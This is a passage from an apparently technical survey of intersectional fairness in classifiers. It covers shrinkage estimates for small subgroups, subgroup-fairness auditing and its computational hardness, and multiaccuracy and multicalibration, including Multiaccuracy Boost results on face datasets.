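Pooling methods use results from groups with shared attributes to improve the estimate for a small subgroup. For Black women over 60, those groups include Black women of other ages, Black men over 60 and white women over 60.

Shrinkage moves each score towards the overall average, and moves less reliable scores further. In one standard version, the estimate is the average plus *w* times the score's difference from the average. The weight *w* is *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²), where *σ* is the group's standard error and *τ* is the spread of true accuracies across groups. Suppose the average is 94%, *τ* is 3 points and a subgroup scores 80%. With 30 photographs, *σ* is about 4.3 points and *w* is 0.32, so the estimate is 89.5%. With 3,000 photographs, *w* is 0.98 and the estimate is 80.3%.

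Herlihy and colleagues instead use a regression that predicts each subgroup's score from a general average, an effect for each race, age band and gender, and a separate effect for that subgroup. The regression minimises the squared prediction errors, with larger groups counting for more, plus a penalty equal to *λ* times the total size of the effects. The estimates match the raw scores exactly when *λ* is zero and are the same for every subgroup when it is very large. They choose a value in between by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on data left out of the fit.

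To test this, they treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the full population and drew repeated samples of 5,000 from them. The regression and two simpler shrinkage methods were all much more accurate than the raw scores, especially for subgroups of 25 or fewer. The regression's intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) also finds that smoothing improves both estimates and intervals, though it leaves auditors to work out which model to use and how much to smooth.

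Pooling assumes that groups resemble each other, but an audit for intersectional unfairness is meant to find a group that doesn't. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) gives the exact condition for the extreme case, in which the central value replaces the group's own estimate. This reduces the expected squared error only if the group's true value is within one standard error of the centre, which is about four points for a subgroup with 30 photographs in the example above. Pooling would improve the estimates for most subgroups but hide the subgroup with a serious problem.

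Some shrinkage methods hide more than others. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) simulated clinical trials, including a scenario in which the treatment failed in just one subgroup. Without shrinkage, the analysis identified that subgroup 51% of the time. With ridge regression, which shrinks all effects smoothly, it did so only 20% of the time. The rate was 52% with the lasso, the type of penalty that Herlihy and colleagues use, and about 65% with two Bayesian methods. These results are for drug trials, but they are a good reason to publish the raw scores next to the pooled ones.

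Some fairness measures start with an assumption about every group, which in effect adds a few imaginary people to it. In very small groups, this assumption can outweigh the data. If an auditor adds one correct and one wrong label to each subgroup, three correct out of three becomes four out of five, and a subgroup with no photographs gets an accuracy of 50%. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) criticises one such measure because, with many protected attributes, its value depends on the assumption rather than the classifier.

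### Merging groups

An auditor can also merge small subgroups into larger ones. This reduces the standard error, but it can also hide the disparity. In the invented table, merging Black women and Black men produces a group with 90% accuracy, the same as the overall average.

Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, used Californian census data to study merging demographic groups. They trained five fairness algorithms and an ordinary neural network to predict things like income and travel time to work. In one experiment they labelled Asian and Pacific Islander people as a single group, as two groups, or as more than ten, such as Hmong and Cambodian. They always measured the largest difference in true positive rates among the finest groups, whichever labels they used in training.

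The finest labels did not always give the fairest results. On travel time, the best result came from an algorithm trained with two groups, which had a largest difference of only 3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may overfit small groups, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from being treated as one. The experiment included only groups with at least 300 people, so it does not show what happens with smaller ones.

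They had similarly mixed results for people whose recorded race was "Other". They tried keeping these people as a separate group, giving each the race of the most similar person in the data, and leaving them out of training. A separate group was often best for predicting employment, but no option was consistently best for predicting income. They conclude that developers need both knowledge of the groups and experiments to choose training labels. For evaluation, they advise using the finest groups available, with error bars, and reporting the larger groups as well.

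Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to predict outcomes for Black women from data on other groups. They trained it on one group at a time, with equal numbers of people, and measured how well it ranked Black women who had the outcome above those who did not (100 is perfect and 50 is chance). For income, the training group hardly mattered, with scores from 75 to 77. For travel time, training on Black women gave a score of 67, compared with 64 for training on Black men, 63 for white women and 59 for white men.

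They then trained on the best mixture of data from Black men and white women. This predicted public health insurance almost as well as training that included Black women, but it predicted travel time less well. The travel-time results were noisy, but they suggest that data on Black men and white women can't always replace data on Black women, even when the model can combine the two in complicated ways.

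## Theorems on checking and enforcing fairness for every subgroup

Even with plenty of photographs, an auditor has to search all the subgroups for one that the classifier treats badly. A developer has the harder job of training a classifier that treats none of them badly. Kearns and colleagues, who showed that a classifier can be fair to each gender and each race but completely unfair to combinations of the two, also proved theorems about both tasks.

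### The definition of subgroup fairness

Subgroup fairness applies to a collection of groups, *G*. Each group is a function *g* of a person's protected attributes *x*, where *g*(*x*) is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. A classifier *D*, which may also use other information, satisfies subgroup fairness for demographic parity if every group in *G* meets the condition

Pr[*g*(*x*) = 1] × |Pr[*D* = 1] − Pr[*D* = 1 | *g*(*x*) = 1]| ≤ *γ*.

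A group's weighted disparity is its share of the population multiplied by the difference between the rate of positive labels in the whole population and the rate in the group. The auditor will accept a weighted disparity of at most *γ*. Kearns and colleagues define a similar condition that compares false positive rates, where the weight is the share of the population who belong to the group and are real negatives.

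The weighted disparity is the number of extra or missing positive labels in the group, divided by the size of the whole population. The invented smile classifier has an overall false positive rate of 10%. At that rate it would wrongly label 5 of the 50 unsmiling Black women "smiling", but it wrongly labels 9. Dividing the 4 extra mistakes by the population of 1,000 gives a weighted disparity of 0.004, which matches the formula's 0.05 × 0.08.

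White women also have a weighted disparity of 0.004, because the classifier makes 16 such mistakes on them instead of 20. Their false positive rate is only 2 percentage points from the average, compared with 8 points for Black women, but the weighted disparities are equal because there are four times as many white women as Black women.

### Why the collection needs structure

The collection can't include every possible set of people. As a group, the 50 unsmiling people whom the smile classifier wrongly labels "smiling" have a false positive rate of 100% and a weighted disparity of 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, eleven times the figure for Black women. An auditor can build such a group for any classifier that makes mistakes, so its existence isn't evidence of discrimination.

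Kearns and colleagues therefore count only groups that a fairly simple rule can pick out from the protected attributes. These rules can be conjunctions, such as "Black and female and over 60". Linear threshold groups, also called halfspaces, form a larger collection. To define one, the auditor gives each attribute a weight, adds up the weights for each person, and includes everyone whose total passes a threshold. This collection includes all the conjunctions, as well as groups like "everyone with at least two of these three attributes".

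The VC dimension of such a collection, the usual measure of its flexibility, is the size of the largest set of people that its groups can split in every possible way. It is *d* + 1 for linear threshold groups on *d* attributes and unbounded for the collection of all possible groups. Kearns and colleagues show that the sample an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. With 18 attributes there are infinitely many linear threshold groups, but their VC dimension is only 19, so a moderate sample is enough to estimate all their weighted disparities. The auditor still has to find the group with the worst disparity, which is difficult.

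### Auditing as a prediction problem

The main theorem connects auditing to machine learning. If a classifier treats some group differently, knowing who belongs to that group helps predict the classifier's decisions. An auditor can therefore look for unfairly treated groups by trying to predict the decisions from the protected attributes alone.

Suppose a classifier labels half of the population positive. A group makes up a share *a* of the population, and its rate of positive labels is *b* above average. The auditor guesses "positive" for everyone in the group and "negative" for everyone else.

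- The guess is right for the members who got the positive label, who make up *a*(½ + *b*) of the population.
- It is also right for the non-members who got the negative label. Half of the population got that label, and *a*(½ − *b*) of the population are members who did, so this leaves ½ − *a*(½ − *b*).

These add up to ½ + 2*ab*, so the guess beats a coin flip by exactly twice the group's weighted disparity, *ab*. If the group's rate is below average instead, the auditor reverses the guess. In the example where only Black men and white women get the positive label, Black men have a weighted disparity of 0.125, so guessing "positive" for Black men alone is right 75% of the time.

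Conversely, any rule that predicts the decisions better than chance picks out a group with a disparity. Finding such a rule is called weak agnostic learning. "Agnostic" means there may be no rule that fits the data perfectly, and "weak" means the learner only has to beat chance by some margin. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing and weak agnostic learning are equivalent, though with looser constants than in this calculation. The same holds for false positives if the auditor looks only at actual negatives.

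When the classifier doesn't give exactly half of the people the positive label, the auditor can instead compare a group's share of the people labelled positive with its share of the people labelled negative. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* proves that the difference between these shares equals the weighted disparity divided by the product of the two labels' frequencies. That product is the same for every group, so the group with the largest difference also has the largest weighted disparity.

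### What worst-case hardness rules out

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can audit every possible dataset for conjunctions or linear threshold groups, because weak agnostic learning is known to be hard for these collections.

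*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves that even when some conjunction predicts 99% of the labels in a dataset, finding a linear rule that predicts just 51% of them is NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for doing so would give polynomial-time methods for many problems that most researchers believe have none.

In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that another hardness assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, is false. This does not affect the NP-hardness result. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the new algorithm solves certain logic problems faster than the hypothesis allowed, but still takes much longer than polynomial time and doesn't speed up NP problems in general.

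These are worst-case results, so auditing could still be easy on well-behaved data. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) studies attributes that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). It gives a method that runs in polynomial time, for any fixed level of precision, on linear threshold groups whose boundary passes through the centre of the data, so that each group contains half the population. For groups with other thresholds, it proves that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a useful audit if Learning With Errors is hard. Learning With Errors is a problem from cryptography that involves telling noisy equations apart from random numbers.

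*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) proved under the same assumption that, even for the half-population groups, a polynomial-time audit can become more precise only extremely slowly as the number of attributes grows.

Auditors may still find unfair groups in practice, because regression and neural networks often work well on learning problems that are hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues point out that their equivalence holds for each dataset separately. If a standard method can predict the classifier's decisions on a particular dataset, it can also audit the classifier there. Anyone can confirm an unfair group it finds by counting, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

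When a collection of groups is small enough, every group can be checked directly. FairFace has 126 full intersections, or 239 groups counting those that leave some attributes unspecified. Checking all 239 against the 10,954 validation photographs takes about 2.6 million steps, which takes a computer almost no time. With 20 yes-or-no attributes there are about 3.5 billion groups, and the same check would take 11 hours at a billion steps per second. Each further attribute triples the time, so 30 attributes would take about 70 years. Checking CelebA's test photographs using all 40 of its labels would take nearly eight million years.

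### The game between a Learner and an Auditor

Kearns and colleagues train a fair classifier through a game between two parts of the training program, the Learner and the Auditor. The Learner chooses a classifier, and the Auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest weighted disparity. If that disparity is above *γ*, the Auditor adds a penalty for it. The Learner then looks for a classifier with the smallest total of errors and penalties, and the game continues.

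The penalty changes how much each mistake adds to the loss. Suppose the Auditor picks Black women in the smile example, because of their high false positive rate, and sets a penalty weight of 1. A false positive, which normally adds 1 to the loss, now adds 1.9 for a Black woman and 0.9 for anyone else. The amount falls for other people because the condition concerns the difference between the rates, which also shrinks when the classifier makes more mistakes on them.

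The Learner and the Auditor now each face an ordinary classification problem in which some mistakes are penalised more heavily than others. The theorems assume that each player has an oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that solves such problems perfectly. The result is a randomised classifier, which picks one of the Learner's classifiers at random for each decision.

Kearns and colleagues give two algorithms for playing the game. In one, the Learner uses Follow the Perturbed Leader, which adds random noise to the losses so far and picks the classifier with the lowest total. Over many rounds, this does almost as well as the best single classifier chosen in hindsight. Each round, the Auditor responds to a sample of the Learner's possible choices. With high probability, the resulting classifier's error is within *ν* of the lowest that any fair classifier of the chosen type can achieve, and no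 group's weighted disparity exceeds *γ* by more than a constant multiple of *ν*.

This algorithm runs in polynomial time if the time spent in the oracles isn't counted, but it is slow. The proof uses 4√*n* ln(2/*δ*)/*ν*⁴ rounds, where *n* is the number of examples and *δ* is the chance of failure. For 1,994 examples, with *δ* and *ν* both at 0.05, that is about 105 million rounds, each with many oracle calls.

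The other algorithm uses Fictitious Play, in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. It is deterministic, and each player solves only one oracle problem per round. Its guarantee is weaker. With perfect oracles, it eventually converges to the best fair classifier, but there is no proof that it does so in a polynomial number of rounds.

### The Communities and Crime experiment

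Kearns and colleagues tested Fictitious Play on Communities and Crime, a dataset that describes 1,994 US communities with 122 features each. The task is to predict whether a community's violent crime rate is in the top 30%, so always answering "no" gives an error of 30%.

The experiment used 18 protected attributes, most of them about race, such as the percentage of Black residents, the average income of Hispanic residents and the racial make-up of the police force. The Learner used linear rules on all 122 features, and the Auditor looked for groups defined by linear thresholds on the 18 protected ones. Since perfect oracles don't exist, both players used linear regression.

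Most runs had nearly converged after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. Varying *γ* produced a range of classifiers, from one with an error of about 21% and no measured unfairness to one with an error of about 12% and a largest weighted disparity of 0.025. A group would have a weighted disparity of 0.025 if, for example, its low-crime communities made up a quarter of the dataset and their false positive rate differed from the average by 10 percentage points.

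Removing all measured unfairness therefore lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points, or 180 more misclassified communities. The fairest classifier was still much more accurate than always answering "no". But "no measured unfairness" means only that the regression found no unfair group. The researchers also measured accuracy and fairness on the same records they used for training, so the experiment doesn't show how fair the classifiers would be on new data. Its groups are sets of communities, so it also can't show how a classifier treats individual Black women, for example.

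### Exact auditing with integer optimisation

An auditor can rule out having missed a worse group by using a method that proves it has found the worst one. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* does this with mixed-integer optimisation, a technique for problems in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Each attribute value, such as "female", has a yes-or-no variable that sets whether the group's description includes it. Constraints count a person as a member only if they have every value in the description. A commercial solver searches for the group with the largest weighted disparity. It can skip large sets of combinations once it has proved that none of them has a larger weighted disparity than the largest found so far.

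The researchers tested the method on five sets of Californian census data with between 4 and 12 protected attributes. The largest collection contained about 56 million conjunctions. They audited the true labels in samples of 50,000 people, which amounts to auditing a perfect classifier for demographic parity. For conjunctions, the solver found the worst group and proved that it was the worst. It could reach the same results in ten minutes, but sometimes not in five.

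For linear threshold groups, the solver couldn't finish the proof within its 10,000-second limit. It still consistently found groups with notably larger weighted disparities than those found by GerryFair, the software Kearns and colleagues released for their method. GerryFair can therefore report that a classifier is fair when it isn't, and the fairest classifiers in the Communities and Crime experiment could also be unfair despite being reported as fair.

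Conjunctions are also easier to interpret. In the data on travel time to work, the worst conjunction was white women. The linear group for the same data was defined by a weighted sum of 18 terms, and it is hard to tell from the formula who belongs to the group.

The researchers used the same approach to train fair classifiers. The solver finds an accurate classifier, searches for a subgroup on which it exceeds the limit, adds a constraint for that subgroup alone, and repeats. It never needed more than 47 constraints, even with millions of subgroups. The limit was 0.01 on most datasets, and the classifiers met it almost exactly on the training data, with a modest loss of accuracy. On new data, they slightly exceeded the limit when the constraints covered only conjunctions, but mostly stayed below 1.5 times the limit.

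Training is much harder to scale up than auditing. The experiments used linear classifiers and small sets of rules, whereas face classifiers are usually neural networks with millions of parameters. But the audit needs only the classifier's decisions and people's protected attributes, plus the correct labels if it checks for false positives. So it could check a neural network on CelebA across many more combinations of attributes than an auditor could list.

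An audit of this kind is only as reliable as the solver. Hsu and colleagues warn that rounding errors and shortcuts can make commercial solvers wrongly report that no solution exists. An auditor would then wrongly conclude that there is no unfair group. A search that runs out of time doesn't prove fairness either, and the training experiments allowed only five minutes for each search.

### The objection about small groups

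A classifier can treat a small group terribly and still pass even a perfect search, because the definition multiplies each group's disparity by its share of the population. If *γ* is 0.01, the classifier will pass however it treats a group with less than 1% of the population. In FairFace's training split, the average subgroup defined by race, gender and age has 0.8% of the photographs. The largest, white women aged 20 to 29, has 3.4%, so a classifier would pass with a disparity of up to 29 percentage points for that group.

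*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) objects that this fails to protect minorities. Its example is a classifier that gives the positive label to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority's share of the population is *p*, its weighted disparity is 0.7*p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.175 when the minority is half of the population, 0.063 when it is a tenth, and 0.007 when it is a hundredth. The classifier treats the minority equally badly in all three cases, but meets a limit of 0.01 only in the last. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) also warns that small subgroups may lack adequate protection under this definition.

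*Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) adds that decision makers may find it hard to interpret a limit on the weighted disparity. It proposes limiting the share of people who belong to groups with a large disparity. Some people can still be left unprotected, but this limit makes their number explicit.

The usual reply is that nobody can measure disparities reliably in tiny groups. Kearns and colleagues say this makes some allowance for small groups necessary, and Hsu and colleagues call the weighting "a concession" to the statistical problem. Ignoring the problem can also make training worse. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* finds that a model penalised for every measured disparity during training uses some of its capacity to fit random noise.

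This reply justifies some allowance for small groups, but a smaller one than subgroup fairness makes. For a given sample size, the standard error of a group's rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's share. Multiplying each disparity by the square root of the share would therefore be enough to make the noise about equal for all groups. For a group with 1% of the population, that would divide the disparity by 10, whereas subgroup fairness divides it by 100.

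More data doesn't help either, because the definition divides the disparity of a group with 0.1% of the population by a thousand, whatever the sample size. It would do so even in a sample of ten million photographs, where the group's 10,000 photographs are enough to measure its rate to within one percentage point.

A better reason for the weighting is that it makes auditing easier to compute. The weighted disparity is a sum over people, so an auditor can use standard prediction methods to search for the worst group. Auditors can keep this advantage and also collect extra photographs of small groups they have reason to worry about, checking those groups separately without the weighting.

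### What fairness on every subgroup costs

The Communities and Crime experiment measures accuracy loss relative to having almost no fairness requirement, so it doesn't show how much more accuracy is lost by requiring fairness for every subgroup than by requiring it for each attribute separately. Requiring it for every subgroup can't reduce accuracy less, because the rate for a single-attribute group is an average of the rates for its subgroups, so if all the subgroups have equal rates, the larger groups do too. An example with three attributes shows that it can reduce accuracy more.

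Suppose that there are three unrelated traits, that half of the population has each one, and that half of the population should get the positive label. Among the people who should get it, 60% have each trait, and the traits are again unrelated. So for each trait, 60% of the people who have it should get the positive label, compared with 40% of those who don't. Suppose also that the classifier could label everyone correctly, so that it makes mistakes only to achieve demographic parity. The table shows the most accurate way to be fair on each trait, and one of the equally accurate ways to be fair on every combination.

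| Traits a person has | Share of population | Should get positive label | Get it: fair on each trait | Get it: fair on every combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 12.5% | 86.4% | 46.4% | 50% |
| Two | 37.5% | 57.6% | 57.6% | 50% |
| One | 37.5% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 50% |
| None | 12.5% | 25.6% | 65.6% | 50% |
| Average error | | | 10.0% | 14.8% |

Requiring demographic parity for every combination of groups lowers accuracy by an extra 4.8 percentage points. Equalized odds would not lower accuracy here, because a perfect classifier satisfies it.

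The solution with fewer mistakes makes all of them on people who have all three traits or none. Changing a label in either of these subgroups reduces the gap on all three traits at once, whereas in the other subgroups a change that reduces the gap on one trait increases it on another. As a result, people with all three traits are less likely to get the positive label than people with none, even though they are the most likely to deserve it.

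The solution with the lower average error misclassifies 40% of the people in each of the two subgroups at the extremes, and no equally accurate solution can bring both error rates below 40%. If the classifier instead gives the positive label to 56% of every subgroup, the average error is still 14.8%, but the highest error rate in any subgroup falls to 30.4%.

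## Predictors built to be accurate on every identifiable subgroup

In the example with three traits, the classifier could have labelled everyone correctly, but demographic parity forced it to make mistakes. Another approach is to require accurate predictions for every subgroup and let the rates of positive labels and errors differ where the groups differ.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) defend this approach with a weather example in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight of the days in A and two in B, so the forecasts were excellent. But anyone who turns them into yes-or-no predictions will predict rain every day in A and never in B. The false positive rate is then 100% in A and 0% in B, which violates equalized odds, although nobody could have known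 in advance which days in A would be dry.

This argument is weaker for photographs, because a smile is usually visible in the picture, whereas next year's weather is uncertain. A classifier that makes more mistakes on one group's faces is therefore probably failing to use information in the pictures.

The approach also measures accuracy against the recorded data, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that it does not address unfairness in that data. If CelebA's annotators applied "Young" more readily to women than to men of the same age, a predictor that matched their labels would do the same.

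### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Suppose a predictor *f* gives each photograph *x* a probability *f*(*x*) instead of a yes-or-no label. Let *y* be 1 if the correct label is positive and 0 if it is negative, and let *C* be a collection of groups, such as all conjunctions of up to four attributes.

Multiaccuracy requires that every group *S* in *C* meet the condition

|E[*f*(*x*) − *y* | *x* in *S*]| ≤ *α*,

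where E means the average. In other words, the average prediction for each group must be within *α* of the group's true share of positives.

Multicalibration requires that, for every group *S* in *C* and every predicted value *v*,

|E[*y* | *x* in *S*, *f*(*x*) = *v*] − *v*| ≤ *α*.

Among the members of a group who get a prediction of 70%, about 70% must be actual positives, and the same goes for every other predicted value. The full definition exempts up to a fraction *α* of each group, because some predicted values are too rare to check.

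Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced both conditions. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) gave the first its current name in *Multiaccuracy* and applied it to classifiers.

An invented example shows that multicalibration is the stronger condition. A predictor estimates the chance that each of 100 Black women is smiling.

| Predicted chance | Women | Really smiling |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 (70%) |
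| 10% | 50 | 15 (30%) |

The average prediction is 50%, and 50 of the 100 women are smiling, so the predictor has no bias on this group. But both predictions are wrong by 20 percentage points. If every other subgroup had the same pattern, the predictor would be perfectly multiaccurate but far from multicalibrated. A multicalibrated predictor must also be multiaccurate, because if each predicted value is about right, so is their average.

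A predictor can also be calibrated on a broad group but miscalibrated on a smaller group within it. Suppose half of the Black women are under 30, and all of the younger women are smiling but none of the older ones are. A predictor that gives every Black woman a 50% chance of smiling is perfectly calibrated for Black women as a whole, but it fails multicalibration if the collection of groups also includes Black women under 30.

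### The cost of multicalibration

To make a predictor multicalibrated, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues sort its predictions into narrow bins, such as 60% to 70%. Their algorithm looks for a group and a bin in which the average prediction is more than *α* away from the observed frequency, and shifts those predictions to close the gap. Since the groups overlap, correcting one group's predictions can create a gap in another, so the algorithm repeats this until no such gaps remain. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) adds that the program must save each correction as a rule and apply the rules, in order, to new predictions, a detail missing from the original pseudocode.

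These corrections improve accuracy. If all the predictions in a bin equal *v* and the true frequency is *m*, correcting them to *m* lowers their mean squared error by (*v* − *m*)². For the 50 women with a prediction of 90%, the reduction is 0.2² = 0.04. The error can't fall below zero, so the algorithm must eventually stop.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that, for any set of predictors, there is a multicalibrated predictor whose mean squared error is less than 6*α* above that of the best predictor in the set. Multicalibration therefore hardly reduces accuracy when *α* is small.

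Building these predictors still takes computing time and data. Finding a badly predicted group is as hard in the worst case as auditing for subgroup fairness. The theorem requires a number of labelled examples proportional to 1/*γ*^1.5, where *γ* is the smallest group's share of the population, so protecting groups a tenth of the size takes about 32 times as many examples.

### How Multiaccuracy Boost works

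Kim and colleagues aim for multiaccuracy, the weaker condition. Their algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, corrects the outputs of a finished classifier, an approach called post-processing. A customer with a fairly small set of labelled photographs, called the audit set, could use it on a commercial product without seeing inside the product.

1. Split the audit set into the photographs that the original classifier rates above 50% and those it rates at 50% or below. For a gender classifier, these are the people it labels as women and the people it labels as men. Keep the full set as well, which makes three sets in all.
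2. On each set, train a simple model, the auditor, to predict the residual *f*(*x*) − *y*, which is positive when the predicted probability is too high and negative when it is too low. Call the auditor's output *h*(*x*).
3. Find the set where the average of *h*(*x*) × (*f*(*x*) − *y*) is largest, which is where the auditor has found the most bias. If this average is at most *α*, stop.
4. Otherwise, multiply the odds of the positive label for every photograph in that set by e^(−*ηh*(*x*)), where *η* is the step size, and return to step 2 with the new predictions.

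The split is useful because a classifier may mistake women for men for quite different reasons than it mistakes men for women. The split also helps preserve the original classifier's accuracy.

For example, suppose a classifier gives a woman a 30% chance of being female, which is odds of 0.43. If the auditor's output for her photograph is −0.9 and the step size is 1, the update multiplies the odds by 2.46, to 1.05. The new probability is 51%, so her label changes to "female".

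Kim and colleagues prove that the number of rounds is at most proportional to the classifier's initial loss divided by *α*². In their theory, each round uses a fresh sample of photographs. If there aren't enough photographs for that, they suggest reusing the same sample and adding noise to reduce overfitting.

### The guarantees and their limits

The formal definition of multiaccuracy averages over the whole population, not within each group. It requires E[*c*(*x*)(*f*(*x*) − *y*)] ≤ *α* for every test *c* in the collection, where *c*(*x*) lies between −1 and 1. If *c* is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the left side is the group's bias multiplied by its share of the population. Subgroup fairness uses the same weighting, which weakens it for small groups.

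It also appears in their bound on a subgroup's error rate, which is

2(*α* + *τ*)/*γ*.

Here *α* is the bias at which the algorithm stops, and *γ* is the smallest share of the population that the subgroup can make up. The remaining term, *τ*, is the average difference, over the whole population, between the auditor's best simple test and an ideal test that classifies everyone in the subgroup correctly. The ideal test equals 1 for the subgroup's real negatives, −1 for its real positives and 0 for everyone outside it.

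The bound holds because a mislabelled photograph has a predicted probability at least 0.5 away from the correct answer. If mislabelled members of the subgroup make up a share *e* of the population, they contribute at least *e*/2 to the bias the ideal test would measure. That bias is at most *α* + *τ*, so *e* is at most 2(*α* + *τ*). Dividing *e* by the subgroup's share of the population gives the subgroup's error rate.

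If *α* + *τ* is 0.005, the bound is 2% for a subgroup with half the population, 10% for one with a tenth, and 100% for one with a hundredth, so it guarantees nothing for the smallest subgroup. The auditor must also be able to predict the correct label within the subgroup, not just who belongs to it.

The "do no harm" guarantee limits how much the correction can raise the error rate of a group that the classifier already handles well. If the auditor tests for the group directly, the group's error rate afterwards is at most three times its original rate plus 4*β*, where *β* can be as small as *α*/*γ*. With *α* = 0.001, a group with a tenth of the population and an original error rate of 1% could end up with a rate as high as 7%. For a group with a hundredth of the population and the same original rate, the limit would be 43%. Kim and colleagues call this bound very pessimistic and do not expect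 any increase.

### Correcting a gender classifier trained on CelebA

Kim and colleagues trained a neural network on CelebA to classify gender, and it was 98.4% accurate on CelebA's test photographs. They then tested it on 6,880 images from LFW+a, a version of the older dataset Labeled Faces in the Wild, and reported an accuracy of 94.4%. (Their table gives an error rate of 5.4%, which would make it 94.6%.)

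They also used the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which the Gender Shades researchers built to be balanced by gender and skin type. It provided 855 images for the audit set and 415 for testing. The table shows the percentage of each group that the classifier mislabelled before and after Multiaccuracy Boost, and after retraining the network's last two layers on the same audit set.

| Test images | Group | Original | Multiaccuracy Boost | Retraining |
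|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a | Black women | 20.4 | 8.2 | 11.6 |
| LFW+a | Black men | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| LFW+a | Other women | 23.4 | 11.7 | 11.1 |
| LFW+a | Other men | 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Pilot Parliaments | Darker-skinned women | 39.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| Pilot Parliaments | Darker-skinned men | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Pilot Parliaments | Lighter-skinned women | 5.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pilot Parliaments | Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

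The original network mislabelled 23.1% of the women in LFW+a but only 0.7% of the men. Its training data, CelebA, contains more women than men, so a shortage of women in that data can't explain the gap.

The auditor was given no information about race or skin type, and gender was used only as the correct answer. It was a linear regression on a compressed description of each image, produced by a separate network trained to compress and reconstruct CelebA photographs. It still found the groups with the most mistakes. In the first round on the Pilot Parliaments images, the three test photographs with the strongest auditor outputs all showed women, both Black and white, and those with the weakest outputs showed men in suits. In the second round, the photographs with the strongest outputs all showed darker-skinned women.

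The improvement for darker-skinned women is too large to be sampling error. The percentages imply that the test included 88 of them and that Multiaccuracy Boost reduced the number of mistakes from 35 to 11. Retraining reduced the number to 6, but with so few photographs the 95% intervals for the two error rates overlap, at 7% to 21% for Multiaccuracy Boost and 3% to 14% for retraining. On LFW+a, Multiaccuracy Boost did better than retraining for Black women, but the difference was small, with about 12 mistakes compared with 17.

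The correction raised men's error rate on LFW+a from 0.7% to 3.2%, even though Kim and colleagues write that post-processing does not significantly affect groups with high accuracy. The network made about 170 fewer mistakes on photographs of women and 135 more on photographs of men. A developer might accept this trade, but the added mistakes on men offset most of the gain for women.

The overall improvement was probably also smaller than reported. The paper gives an overall error rate of 4.1% on LFW+a after the correction, but 6.0% for Black people and 4.9% for everyone else. The overall rate can't be lower than both group rates, and weighting them by group size gives about 5.0%. Retraining achieved an error rate of 3.8%.

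The main advantage of Multiaccuracy Boost is therefore that it works without access to the network. It also needs less data than retraining, which it caught up with or overtook when Kim and colleagues used a smaller audit set.

### Whether a well-trained model needs the correction

For a neural network that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, Multiaccuracy Boost also reduced the error rate from 19.3% to 14.7%. The audit set came from the same data as the training set, so the network had failed to learn patterns that a small decision tree could find. Kim and colleagues concede that poor training of their initial models may explain part of their results.

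Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) studied the question on a much larger scale in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 models for tabular data, such as census and bank records, and 1,700 times on models for images and text. For each dataset, they chose 10 to 20 overlapping groups and measured the calibration error, roughly the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, in the group where it was highest.

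On four of the five tabular datasets, post-processing improved well-calibrated models, including simple neural networks, by at most about one percentage point. On the fifth, a set of mortgage applications, it improved them by three to seven points. Models that were poorly calibrated to begin with often improved by five points or more.

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues helped in five of six tests on larger image and language models. In two of the six, the models predicted hair colour in CelebA. The vision transformer in the table was pretrained on other images before training on CelebA, while the ResNet-50 was trained from scratch.

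| Model | Measure | Ordinary training | Multicalibration | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Worst-group calibration error | 6.8 points | 3.1 points | 5.7 points |
| Vision transformer | Accuracy | 92.0% | 92.6% | 92.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Worst-group calibration error | 2.8 points | 2.4 points | 5.1 points |
| ResNet-50 | Accuracy | 94.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% |

Isotonic regression is an older method that ignores groups. It fits a single rising curve that converts predicted probabilities into observed frequencies for everybody.

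Multicalibration more than halved the transformer's worst-group error, but the uncorrected ResNet-50's error was still slightly lower. Correcting the ResNet-50 made little difference to its calibration and lowered its accuracy by about a point. Accuracy probably fell because post-processing needs photographs that the model has not trained on, so the corrected models had fewer to learn from. Isotonic regression has the same requirement, and accuracy fell by about as much.

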